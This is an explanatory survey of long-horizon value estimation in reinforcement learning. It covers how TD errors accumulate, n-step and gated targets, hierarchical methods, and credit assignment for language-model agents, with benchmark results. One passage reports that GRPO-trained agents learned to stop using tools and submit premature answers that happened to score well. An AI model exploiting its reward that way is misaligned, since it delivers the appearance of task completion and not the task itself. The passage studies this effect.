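The price of relying on estimates is that their errors add up. Xu and colleagues work this out for an agent that follows a fixed policy for H steps, with nothing left to chance and no discounting, and whose critic knows the value of the final state. Let Qₜ be the estimate at step t and rₜ the reward. The residual at that step is

eₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − Qₜ₊₁

The true values leave no residual, because each one equals the reward plus the next true value. Subtracting their equation from this one gives eₜ = εₜ − εₜ₊₁, where ε is the value error. The error at any step is therefore the residual there plus the error at the next step. Working backwards from the end, where the error is 0,

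εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_H₋₁

So the value error is exactly the sum of the residuals from that step on, for any critic and at any point in training.

For example, suppose an agent is three steps from its goal and each step costs 1, so the true values are −3, −2 and −1. A critic that estimates −2.4, −1.6 and −0.9 has residuals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. These add up to 0.6, which is the error in the first estimate (−2.4 instead of −3).

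Training reduces the *TD loss*, the average of the squared residuals, but the agent acts on values that contain their sum. If the residuals behave like random noise, with an average of zero and little correlation between steps, they partly cancel. The typical (root-mean-square) error at the start is then about

√(H × TD loss)

If the TD loss is 0.01, this is 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 10,000 steps, but an engineer who watches only the loss sees no difference.

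How much harm an error of 10 does depends on the choice. If two actions lead to routes that soon rejoin, both value estimates contain the same later residuals, which cancel when the agent compares the estimates. If the actions lead to separate futures of 10,000 steps, as they often do in long-term decisions, the errors don't cancel, and the agent can't reliably rank two options whose true values differ by less than about 10.

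### What longer targets cost

An n-step target cuts the chain from H links to H/n, but it follows n − 1 further recorded actions before it reaches an estimate. The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, and measures how much better the action is than what the agent's policy would do on average. If that policy is close to the best one, no recorded action has an advantage much above zero, and bad actions have advantages well below zero. An n-step target adds up these shortfalls, which don't cancel as random residuals do because nearly all of them have the same sign.

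Combining the two effects, Xu and colleagues get

error² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

where L is the loss for n-step targets and A is the average advantage of the recorded actions that the targets pass through. For H = 100, A = −0.01 and a loss held at 0.01, the terms are:

| n | Residual term | Bias term | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
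| 10 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The best choice here is n = 2, and it helps only a little. With the same data quality, a longer task favours shorter targets, because the bias grows in proportion to H and the accumulated noise only with its square root. At H = 1,000, the error is 3.2 for n = 1 and 5.5 for n = 2. If the recorded actions are ten times better, with A = −0.001, the error at H = 1,000 falls from 3.2 for n = 1 to 1.3 for n = 10 and 1.0 for n = 100. Whether long targets help therefore depends heavily on how good the recorded behaviour is. The formula is rough, since it ignores interactions between the two terms and, in practice, the loss changes with n.

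### When residuals are not random

The true error can be much larger than the square-root rule predicts. If every residual is 0.01, the TD loss is only 0.0001 and the rule predicts an error of 1 over 10,000 steps, but the true error is 100. Xu and colleagues describe one way the residuals can all have the same sign. If every reward is negative and the critic's estimates are all pulled slightly towards zero, every residual is positive.

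Errors can also grow more slowly than the rule predicts. If a positive residual tends to follow a negative one, most of the sum cancels. A critic that stores a separate number for every state and is trained until it fits exactly has no residuals. Residuals persist in neural networks because the network can't represent the values perfectly, training stops early, and the targets come from a copy of the critic that lags behind the current one. This copy, the *target network*, keeps training stable.

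Discounting limits how much residuals accumulate, because it multiplies a residual k steps later by γᵏ. If the residuals are uncorrelated, the variance of their discounted sum is at most that of 1/(1 − γ²) undiscounted residuals, or about 100 at γ = 0.995. With a loss of 0.01, the typical error is then at most about 1, however long the task is. But this discount also gives a reward 10,000 steps away almost no weight, so the error stays small only because the critic's estimate effectively omits distant outcomes. At γ = 0.9999, that reward keeps more than a third of its full weight, but the limit on the typical error rises to about 7.

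### A lock with 4,096 states

Park and colleagues tested whether errors accumulate in this way, using a task called the combination lock. The task has a row of states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the beginning, and the agent has to learn which is which. The agent receives a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches the end. The researchers varied the length from 256 to 4,096 states, used no discounting, and compared one-step with 64-step targets in a standard deep Q-learning algorithm.

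The one-step version's success rate fell faster as the lock grew longer. Each state's true value is known (it is the negative of the number of steps left), so Park and colleagues could measure value errors directly. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger value errors, which increased with distance from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target network updates helped little or not at all.

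The comparison favors long targets because, in the data for the 64-step version, each segment contained either 64 correct actions or 64 wrong ones, so a segment that began correctly never went wrong later. The lock therefore shows the harm done by a long chain of estimates but provides little evidence about the harm done by poor recorded actions.

### A billion transitions

In their main experiments, Park and colleagues tested whether more data can make up for a long horizon. They used four of the hardest simulated tasks from OGBench, a set of benchmarks for learning from recorded behaviour. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes to given positions. In two others, it solves a "Lights Out" puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. For each task, they generated up to a billion transitions,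 about 1,000 times the usual amount, using scripts that moved cubes, pressed buttons or wandered through the maze at random.

The researchers also removed other sources of difficulty by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and dropping test goals that seemed to require generalising beyond the data. On smaller versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, the standard methods generally improved with more data, which suggests that neither the scripts nor the code was at fault.

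On the full tasks, the scores of the four standard methods often levelled off far below 100 per cent, and none of the methods ever solved a goal with eight cubes. Flow behavioural cloning only imitates the data. Implicit Q-learning estimates the value of the better recorded actions. Contrastive learning, described in the previous section, avoids TD. SAC+BC trains a policy to maximise the value estimated by a one-step TD critic while staying close to the recorded actions.

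Park and colleagues then tried nine remedies on SAC+BC with the billion-transition data. They enlarged its networks up to 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, and the largest took eight days to train. They also tried transformers, ten critics instead of two, extra regularisation, a more flexible type of policy, lower learning rates, slower target updates, larger batches and five times as much training. Several of these helped in the maze, and larger networks and transformers also helped on some other tasks, but none improved results across tasks as much as shortening the horizon did.

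N-step targets shorten the chain of value estimates, but the policy's horizon also needs shortening. Even with a perfect critic, the policy has to learn which action suits each combination of state and distant goal, and in a maze this depends on the whole layout. A *hierarchical* policy splits this problem into two easier ones. A high-level policy picks a subgoal some 25 or 50 steps ahead, and a low-level policy picks actions to reach it.

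SHARSA, the method that Park and colleagues introduce, shortens both. Its name stands for state, high-level action, reward, state, high-level action, and it chooses what to do as follows:

1. A high-level policy, trained to imitate the data, proposes 32 subgoals.
2. A critic estimates the value of heading for each subgoal. It learned from n-step targets, so each link in its chain covers 25 or 50 steps.
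3. The agent selects the subgoal with the highest estimate.
4. A low-level policy, also trained by imitation, chooses an action that leads towards it.

The agent compares complete proposals because subgoals often can't be meaningfully adjusted in small steps. For example, a button is either on or off. A variant, double SHARSA, adds a second critic that chooses among several proposed low-level actions.

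The table gives average success rates in per cent. The first three columns are for a billion transitions and the last is for 100 million.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow behavioural cloning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 0 | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| Contrastive learning | 0 | 19 | 12 | 76 |
| SAC+BC | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with n-step targets | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
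| Hierarchical cloning | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| HIQL (hierarchical policy, one-step critic) | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

The two versions of SAC+BC give the cleanest comparison because they have the same network size and, apart from the length of the target, the same training objective. Longer targets raised success from 16 to 71 per cent on the smaller puzzle and from 36 to 91 per cent in the maze. They made no difference with eight cubes, where only the hierarchical methods had any real success. SHARSA and its variant are the only methods with substantial scores on all four tasks, but both did worse in the maze than plain n-step targets.

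No method mastered all four tasks, and the averages hide how uneven the successes were. With eight cubes, SHARSA reached the first of five test goals 99 per cent of the time and almost never reached the other four. More data didn't always help. On the same task, SHARSA scored 36 per cent with 100 million transitions and 21 per cent with a billion. Park and colleagues acknowledge that errors still accumulate with two levels of hierarchy, though less than before, and that n-step methods assume the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal within each short segment.

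### Letting the critic decide when to continue

Records from real managers and robots mix good and bad actions, so no single n suits all of them. The method that Xu and colleagues propose, horizon-scalable Q-learning (HQL), decides at each recorded action whether the target should continue through it. The agent first draws N alternative actions from a model that imitates the recorded behaviour. If the critic rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best alternative, a *gate* c is set to 1 and the target continues. Otherwise c is 0 and the target stops there with an ordinary estimate:

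Yₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) + γcₜ₊₁(Yₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁))

The first two terms are the one-step target. The last term corrects the critic's current estimate using the rest of the record.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a critic values the standing orchard at 8, when its true value is 10. In the record, the manager tends the trees for two seasons, earning a reward of 1 in each, and leaves them idle for a third, earning 0. The one-step target for the first season is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. The three-step target includes the idle season, so it falls to 1 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 × 8 = 7.73, which would move the estimate further from the true value. HQL includes the second season but stops before the third, so its target is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 8 = 8.38.

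Older methods make a similar correction based on how likely the agent's policy is to choose the recorded action, relative to the policy that produced the data. Many current robot policies turn random noise into an action in several steps and don't provide these probabilities. Xu and colleagues show that the unknown probabilities cancel for a common family of policies, and that the gate is the limit of a valid correction as the policy concentrates on the best actions in the data. The underlying guarantee applies to critics that store a separate value for each state and action.

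The first tests of HQL used combination locks with 512 to 4,096 states, and some of the correct actions in the 64-step segments were replaced with wrong ones. The 64-step method failed as soon as wrong actions were introduced, even when 88 per cent of the segments had no errors. HQL had smaller value errors than both the one-step and 64-step methods at every length.

The square-root rule does not fully explain the results of the same experiment. With no wrong actions in the segments, the error of one-step TD grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. If the residuals stayed the same size, the rule would predict growth by a factor of less than 3, and the error would grow only by a factor of 8 even if all the residuals had the same sign. The residuals must therefore have grown too, perhaps because a million updates were too few to carry values along the longer lock. The experiment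 is good evidence that one-step TD performs poorly on long chains, but not that its errors grow at the predicted rate.

On OGBench, Xu and colleagues used six groups of tasks lasting 500 to 4,000 steps. Each agent trained for a million updates on recorded data and another million while collecting its own. The methods they compared against included *Q-chunking*, which treats eight actions in a row as a single decision, and *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026). *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* keeps one-step targets but penalises the critic when its estimates violate certain n-step inequalities. For instance, apart from the effects of luck, the best achievable value from the start of a recorded stretch can't be lower than the reward earned during it plus the best achievable value from where it ended. Abraham and colleagues report that this method beats both one-step and n-step TD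 at a similar running time.

| Method | Success after recorded data | Success after own experience |
|---|---|---|
| HQL | 40% | 74% |
| HQL with chunks of actions | 41% | 81% |
| Long-horizon Q-learning | 34% | 62% |
| Q-chunking | 21% | 45% |

The best ordinary TD method, with 8-step targets, finished at 49 per cent. A version of HQL without the gate did worst on average, so the gate accounts for much of the gain. After training on the recorded data (first column), HQL led long-horizon Q-learning by only 6 or 7 points, which matters for an owner who has only old records. In the giant humanoid maze, HQL succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts after the recorded data and 28 per cent at the end.

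About 77 per cent of HQL's targets covered a single step, 17 per cent covered two, and none covered more than six of the sixteen available. With N = 4, a recorded action no different in quality from the alternatives would rank first one time in five, so short targets are to be expected. The method seems to work by following only the recorded actions that the critic scores in roughly the top fifth.

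Another test used eight robot-arm tasks from OCBench, a newer benchmark whose maximum episode lengths range from 1,000 to 5,000 steps. HQL with chunks of 25 actions succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for 100-step targets and 46 per cent for 200-step targets. Xu and colleagues ran each method only once per task, so part of the difference may be chance. At 50 steps a second, the longest of these episodes lasts 100 seconds. In this research, "long-horizon" means many decisions, which is a different problem from waiting years for a result.

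Xu and colleagues note that the gate is limited by its reliance on the critic's own ranking. If the critic overrates neglect, the gate opens for it. The recorded rewards that follow may correct the mistake, but only if the harm shows up in the record or in an accurate later estimate.

### What short segments leave out

Shortening the horizon can also change the goal. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) define horizon reduction as learning only from segments of a fixed length, and prove that even unlimited data may then not be enough to identify the best policy. In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between a greedy action with a reward of 1 and a patient action with a reward of 0. If it chooses the greedy action even once, the episode ends in a trap with a penalty larger than all the greedy rewards combined.

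In the orchard, the greedy action could be irrigating with salty water. Suppose this adds 1 to each of the next ten harvests, but any salt in the soil kills the trees in season eleven, at a loss of 100. Using salty water every season is worth 10 − 100 = −90, and never using it is worth 0. An agent that counts only the next ten seasons of rewards compares 10 with 0, so it uses the salty water.

The proof assumes that the learner never receives any information from beyond the segment. Nidadala and Guthi count n-step targets among the methods at risk, but the n-step targets of Park and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues end with a value estimate. If the agent's state includes the salt in the soil, a critic can learn that salty soil in season ten is worth −100 and then pass this value back n seasons at a time. The example therefore shows that a cut-off with no value estimate fails, but it largely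 does not apply to methods that bootstrap, provided three conditions hold.

The state must record the salt in the soil. Otherwise, all orchards in season ten get the same value estimate, however salty their soil is, and a one-step critic's estimate for the greedy action is higher by exactly 1 in every season.

The records must also include enough data on clean soil to estimate its value. If the previous manager had a 90% chance of using salty water each season, the chance that the soil was still clean after nine seasons is one in a billion. A critic trained on such records has almost no data from which to estimate the value of a clean orchard, so its estimate is unreliable.

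Finally, the critic must estimate the value of good behaviour, not just recorded behaviour. If it learns what happens when this manager stays in charge, using clean water this season is worth 8.1 − 100 = −91.9, because he will almost certainly salt the soil later. Using salty water is worth −90.9, so the greedy action looks better even though both values are correct for this manager. Q-learning avoids this mistake by assuming the best action at every later step. SHARSA's critic can make it because it learns the value of recorded behaviour. SHARSA could still avoid it by choosing "clean soil in season ten" as a subgoal, but only if its high-level policy, which imitates the manager, happened to propose that subgoal.

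Nidadala and Guthi give two more examples in which the first action decides the final reward. In one, the training segments start after that action, and in the other, the agent's representation merges the two branches until the end. These examples apply mainly to models trained on cropped segments with no critic to connect them. They conclude that shortening the horizon is safe only if the segments reveal the differences between policies, or ranking policies by truncated returns gives the same order as ranking them by full returns, or the data and representation preserve every distinction that matters. They report no experiments, so it is unknown how often practical tasks fail to meet any of these conditions.

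### Earlier answers

Well before these methods, in 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described *options* as a way to shorten long chains of decisions. An option is a course of action that runs for many steps, with a policy, a condition for starting and a condition for stopping. If "fill the reservoir" takes 60 days, the agent can update the value of the first day from the value of the last in one step instead of 60. The agent can also plan over a few options instead of many actions, but its plans are only as good as the options available. Nidadala and Guthi make the same point about hierarchies in general, which assume that good short pieces combine into good long-term behaviour.

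RUDDER moves the reward instead. A network learns to predict the final return from the events so far, and the agent receives each change in the prediction as a reward at the step where it occurs. Suppose the predicted chance of a harvest worth 1 is 0.2 at the start, 0.8 after grafting, and 1 once the fruit is ripe. The agent receives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at these moments. The total is still 1, but most of it arrives when the agent grafts the trees. The hard part is now training the network, which has to learn from complete records that grafting matters.

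When an agent strongly recalls an earlier moment, *temporal value transport* adds part of the agent's current value estimate to the reward for that moment. For example, if the agent inspects a valve in spring and recalls the inspection during a summer drought, the credit skips the months between and goes directly to the inspection. An action that the agent never recalls gets no credit this way, even if it was decisive, and a strongly recalled moment can get credit for an outcome it didn't affect.

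### Signs of a bad long-horizon critic

A falling TD loss shows that neighbouring estimates are becoming more consistent. To check their accuracy, an engineer can run the agent's policy to the end of many episodes and compare the critic's predictions with the actual returns. It helps to sort the comparisons by steps remaining. If predictions are accurate near the end and get steadily worse towards the start, errors are accumulating, as Park and colleagues saw in the combination lock.

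The average residual, with its sign, is a cheap second check. It can reveal the small same-sign residuals that a low loss hides.

An engineer can also retrain the critic with a different n. If the two critics' estimates agree for late states but not for early ones, at least one critic is wrong about the long term. If the estimates fall as n grows and are lower than the policy's actual return, poor recorded actions are probably lowering the longer targets. With HQL, the share of open gates can also hint at problems. If the gate almost never opens, the method has effectively become one-step TD. If it nearly always opens on mediocre data, the critic's ranking is suspect.

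Two critics trained from different random starting points should at least rank the same action first. If their value estimates for early actions differ by more than the gap between the best and second-best actions, the agent's early choices are close to arbitrary. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, since both critics may share a bias.

Poor performance has other causes too, and trying a smaller version of the task helps separate them. If a method succeeds with two cubes but fails with eight, the cause is probably not a simple coding error. If more data and a larger network don't help, the long horizon is a likely cause, though the policy may be failing rather than the critic. Comparing the critic's estimates with actual returns can show which one is failing.

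All of these checks can miss the problem when a critic was trained without examples of the outcome it is supposed to predict, like the critic in the previous section whose records contain no dead orchards. To detect the problem, the engineer needs examples of dying orchards from other growers or a simulator. When the real outcome is fifty seasons away, the engineer can compare predictions with returns only in a simulator, and the comparison is only as good as the simulator's model of how trees die.

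## Estimating long-term value in language-model agents

Language-model agents also have to learn from delayed outcomes, but their actions are pieces of text. The model writes in small units called *tokens*, and software carries out some of that text as commands, such as running a search or editing a file. The software then adds the results to the model's input, and the model writes its next action. The state is therefore roughly the text so far.

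Suppose the orchard's owner asks such an agent to buy frost-hardy saplings online for under $200. In one attempt, the agent opens an irrelevant page, finds the right variety and pays. A program checks the order and returns 1 if it meets the request and 0 otherwise. Longer tasks can take hundreds of actions and still produce only one such number.

During training, the agent attempts a batch of tasks, and the training algorithm assigns an advantage to every token. It then makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. According to *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and keep updates stable.

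### PPO and its critic

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a critic alongside the agent. The critic is typically a copy of the language model that outputs a number instead of text. It predicts the final reward from the text so far. If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and rewards are not discounted, this prediction is an estimate of the probability of success.

Suppose the critic gives the shopping agent a 0.3 chance at the start, 0.3 after the irrelevant page and 0.7 once it has found the right variety. The purchase then succeeds. There are two simple ways to give the three actions credit:

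- The change in the estimate gives 0, +0.4 and +0.3.
- The final result minus the estimate before each action gives +0.7, +0.7 and +0.3.

Crediting each action with the change in the critic's estimate shows in a single attempt that the irrelevant page was useless, but only if the critic is right. Comparing the estimate with the final result gives the page undeserved credit in this attempt. Over many attempts that credit averages out to zero, because attempts that open the page succeed 30 per cent of the time, as the critic predicted. PPO can mix the two methods using a setting λ, where 0 uses only changes in the estimate and 1 uses only the comparison with the final result. This is similar to choosing between one-step TD and Monte Carlo targets. PPO also *clips* its updates, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, in one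 round.

### GRPO and the group average

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, has no critic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the attempt's score. In a successful attempt, opening the irrelevant page gets +1.73, the same as finding the right variety. If another attempt finds the right variety but orders too many saplings, finding the variety gets −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the agent learns nothing from the task.

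A useless action appears in successes and failures alike, so its scores tend to cancel over many attempts. But in a long task, many actions share each score, and it takes more attempts to tell them apart. Another weakness, which Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, is that the group average describes the agent's prospects at the start and doesn't change as the agent makes progress. If an agent reaches a point where success is 90 per cent likely and then ruins the attempt with one action, an accurate critic penalizes that action by 0.9. GRPO gives the same −0.58 to every action in the attempt, including the good ones that came before.

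Larger groups only partly help. For a task with a 50 per cent success rate, Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that increasing the group from 8 to 16 attempts reduces the baseline's typical error from 0.19 to 0.13. The baseline still applies only to the start of the task.

GRPO became popular despite these weaknesses because it doesn't need a critic. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando Ceron and colleagues call the move away from critics largely pragmatic, since critics take a lot of compute to train at the size of modern language models and often fail when rewards are sparse and reasoning is long. However, GRPO training must wait for the slowest attempt in each group.

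### Credit for single steps without a critic

HCAPO, the method that Tan and colleagues introduce, uses hindsight to decide which actions deserve credit. After a successful attempt, the language model reads the history again with the successful outcome added to its input, and calculates how probable each of its actions now looks. In theory, an action's credit should be multiplied by

ρ = (probability of the action given the outcome) / (probability of the action beforehand)

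An action that looks twice as probable once success is known gets twice the credit. Tan and colleagues consider the denominator of this ratio too hard to compute, so they replace it with the average hindsight score of all actions in the same attempt. They limit how large or small the ratio can get, normalise the resulting credit and add it to the GRPO score. In successful attempts, they set any negative hindsight credit to zero.

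HCAPO can favour routine actions because it divides an action's hindsight score by the average hindsight score in the attempt, rather than by the action's probability before the outcome is known. Suppose the agent clicks the only button on a page, and this action has a probability of 0.9 both before and after the outcome is known. The true ratio is 1, so the click deserves no extra credit. But if the average hindsight score in the attempt is 0.6, HCAPO's ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the click gets extra credit. The method also relies on the model to recognise which actions led to success, which may be hard in an unfamiliar task.

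Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on two common benchmarks, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ALFWorld (household tasks carried out through text commands). HCAPO raised success from GRPO's 66.1 per cent to 73.8 on WebShop and from 77.6 to 91.4 on ALFWorld. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9.

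Another critic-free approach, GiGPO, compares actions taken in the same situation. For example, if several attempts reach the same product page, it compares what happened after each one left the page. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which combines these local comparisons with the score of the whole attempt. GACA gives the local comparison more weight at steps where the model assigned its response a low probability. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 96.9 per cent on ALFWorld. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each attempt reduced this to 88.5 per cent, so it matters which steps get more weight on the local comparison.

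Credit can also come from the program that scores the task. For the sapling order, that program might check the variety, the price and the payment separately. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces each check to the action that determined its result and adjusts the credit for that action. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the paper reports 91.0 per cent on ALFWorld and 81.7 on WebShop, compared with 72.8 and 56.8 for GRPO. Like a reward machine, the method uses the known structure of the task instead of a prediction. It therefore needs a scoring program that engineers can split into separate checks, and it uses the ordinary group score wherever it can't link a check to an action.

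### FOCUS

A more direct way to estimate the value of an intermediate point is to restart from it several times and average the results. VinePPO does this in place of a critic, but every restart requires another run of the language model. In *FOCUS*, Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) train a critic and use restarts to correct it where they expect the most benefit.

Their restart points come from *compaction*. An agent on a long task can run out of room for its history, so it periodically replaces the history with a summary and carries on. FOCUS treats each stretch between summaries as one step and works as follows:

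1. The agent attempts the task, and the critic estimates the chance of success at each summary.
2. FOCUS selects the summary where one more continuation should reduce the error in the value estimate most, and runs a continuation from there. It repeats this until the budget runs out.
3. It combines the critic's estimate V with the average G of n continuations: (V + nG)/(1 + n).
4. Each stretch receives the change in these combined values as its advantage, plus any reward earned along the way. The critic trains towards G.

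For example, suppose the critic estimates 0.8 at some summary, and three continuations from it all fail without reaching another summary. The combined value is (0.8 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.2. If a continuation reaches another summary, that summary's combined value counts towards G.

The selection rule favours points where the evidence contradicts the critic. Suppose the critic assigns 0.8 to each of two summaries, and FOCUS has one result from each. Its formula then gives an expected benefit from another continuation of 0.06 where the result was a failure and 0.01 where it was a success.

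Jiang and colleagues tested FOCUS on three benchmarks. In DeonticBench, the agent applies tax law and airline baggage rules to particular cases. In BrowseComp-Plus, it answers questions that require many searches of a fixed collection of documents. In LocBench, it reads a report of a software problem and finds the files that need changing. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, with a critic of the same size. All methods had the same limit on generated text in each training step. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out tasks, and the last column gives the 90 per cent interval for FOCUS's lead over GRPO in percentage points.

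| Task and model | Untrained | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS | Lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeonticBench, 9B | 45.9 | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 | 0.6 to 7.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 9B | 29.7 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 2.4 to 12.1 |
| LocBench, first choice, 9B | 62.1 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 | −1.2 to 8.1 |
| LocBench, top five, 9B | 67.8 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 80.5 | −2.3 to 2.3 |
| DeonticBench, 27B | 73.4 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 76.3 | −1.2 to 5.3 |

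The evidence is good for BrowseComp-Plus but weaker for the rest. On LocBench and with the larger model, the interval includes zero, so the lead could be due to chance.

When Jiang and colleagues kept the critic but chose the restart points at random, accuracy on DeonticBench fell to 52.7 per cent, almost the same as GRPO's. With a different selection rule, which favours points likely to produce both successes and failures, accuracy was 55.9 per cent. Choosing the restart points well therefore seems to matter, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer FOCUS's rule to that one. On BrowseComp-Plus, training without the extra continuations was slower, especially early on.

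Late in training, the GRPO agents made far fewer tool calls on all three benchmarks. They increasingly submitted an answer right after a summary, even when they still had documents to read. Jiang and colleagues suspect that scoring whole attempts can easily reinforce a premature answer that happens to be right. The VinePPO agents kept using their tools but scored below GRPO in all the 9B tests, so sustained tool use alone did not produce better results. VinePPO used only one extra continuation per summary to estimate value, which makes the estimate very noisy.

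FOCUS also used an extra GPU for its critic. Jiang and colleagues did not run ordinary PPO on the three long benchmarks, so the results don't show how much of the gain a standard critic would have achieved.

### From Outcomes to Steps

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary PPO critic in *From Outcomes to Steps*. At points in ALFWorld and WebShop attempts, they sampled several possible actions, continued the attempt to the end several times after each one, and checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as their average results. The rankings were less accurate the further the decision was from the end, and close to random guessing for the most distant decisions. Errors that build up along a chain of estimates could explain this. But an early action may also make little difference to the outcome, in which case a few runs can't establish which action is better,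 and even a perfect critic could score poorly.

Their method, SCALE, gives the critic a second output that predicts the probability of success. An action gains credit for raising this probability and loses credit for lowering it, with later changes counting progressively less. SCALE multiplies this credit by a weight based on how reliable the success predictions have been, then adds the result to the usual PPO advantage. For example, if half the attempts in a batch succeed, always predicting 0.5 would give an average squared error of 0.25. A critic with an error of 0.15 would score 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4. If it also explains 40 per cent of the variation in outcomes, its weight is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A critic that does no better than the constant prediction gets a weight of 0, which leaves ordinary PPO.

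When the only reward is 1 for success and nothing is discounted, both outputs of SCALE's critic have the same correct value, so any improvement must come from how the critic learns. SCALE trains the second output as a yes-or-no prediction, which may suit a neural network better than fitting a return. With graded rewards, such as WebShop's score for how well a product matches the request, the two outputs have different correct values.

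Liu and colleagues compared SCALE with other methods on ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld (simple science experiments), AppWorld (tasks in simulated phone and computer applications) and BFCL-v4 (requests that require calling the right software functions). The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The column for the best critic-free rival shows the highest score on each benchmark, drawn from three different methods.

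| Benchmark | PPO | GRPO | Best critic-free rival | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.4 | 77.6 | 94.5 | 97.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 24.0 | 49.1 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 79.7 | 83.8 |
| AppWorld | 27.4 | 30.7 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| BFCL-v4 | 34.8 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 44.3 |

Plain PPO scores lower than GRPO on three of the five benchmarks, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it also scores lower on ALFWorld and WebShop. SCALE outperforms the best critic-free method on every benchmark, though by only 0.5 to 4.1 points. With another model, Qwen3-8B, a critic-free method scores 50.4 on AppWorld and SCALE scores 49.1.

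Predicting success accounts for only part of SCALE's advantage over PPO. When Liu and colleagues removed the success output from the Qwen3-8B version, it scored 43.3 per cent on BFCL-v4 and 39.9 per cent on AppWorld, compared with 51.8 and 49.1 for the full method and 36.3 and 26.7 for PPO. Without that output, SCALE should be close to PPO, so something else must account for the remaining gap.

One possibility is that SCALE estimates value once per action, whereas PPO usually does so for every token. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, also argue for estimating value per action, because the environment responds only after the agent finishes an action. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, CAPO reached 94.5 per cent on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model, 14 points more than PPO.

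### Critics that see the answer

The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the agent will never have. *Le Critique* calls such a critic a *privileged value function*. For example, a critic given the solution to a Sudoku puzzle can judge a half-filled grid by comparing it with the solution, whereas an ordinary critic would have to work out much of the solution first.

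The extra information given to the critic must not depend on what the agent is about to write, apart from what the history already reveals. The solution to the puzzle meets this condition, as do other attempts at the same task and their rewards. The result of the current attempt does not, because a critic given that result could predict every reward perfectly, so every advantage would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing.

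Venkatraman and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on Sudoku, a mixture of reasoning puzzles, and a task of predicting program inputs and outputs. The privileged critic received the answers for Sudoku and the puzzles, and three other attempts with their rewards for the program task. It produced the highest training reward in every comparison, and its largest improvement over an ordinary critic was on Sudoku. The ordinary critic did worse than the group average on Sudoku and slightly worse on the program task. Each result comes from two or three runs.

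The group average can also protect the agent from a bad critic. A method called TETHER uses the baseline

(1 − ρ) × (average reward of the other attempts) + ρ × (critic's estimate)

Training starts with ρ = 0. After each batch, TETHER calculates which mixture would have predicted the rewards best, and moves ρ towards it for the next batch. TETHER did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, which included formal mathematics. It beat the group average on two tasks, matched it on one, and did worse on Sudoku.

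Critics may have performed poorly partly because of how λ was set. Venkatraman and colleagues note that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, who helped make critic-free training popular, reported comparing only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 for long tasks. At λ = 0.95, a reward 200 tokens away keeps about 0.004 per cent of its weight, so the agent learns almost entirely from the critic's estimates. Venkatraman and colleagues tried λ = 0.99989, at which a reward 8,192 tokens away keeps about 40 per cent of its weight. This setting clearly beat λ = 1 on the reasoning puzzles for both kinds of critic.

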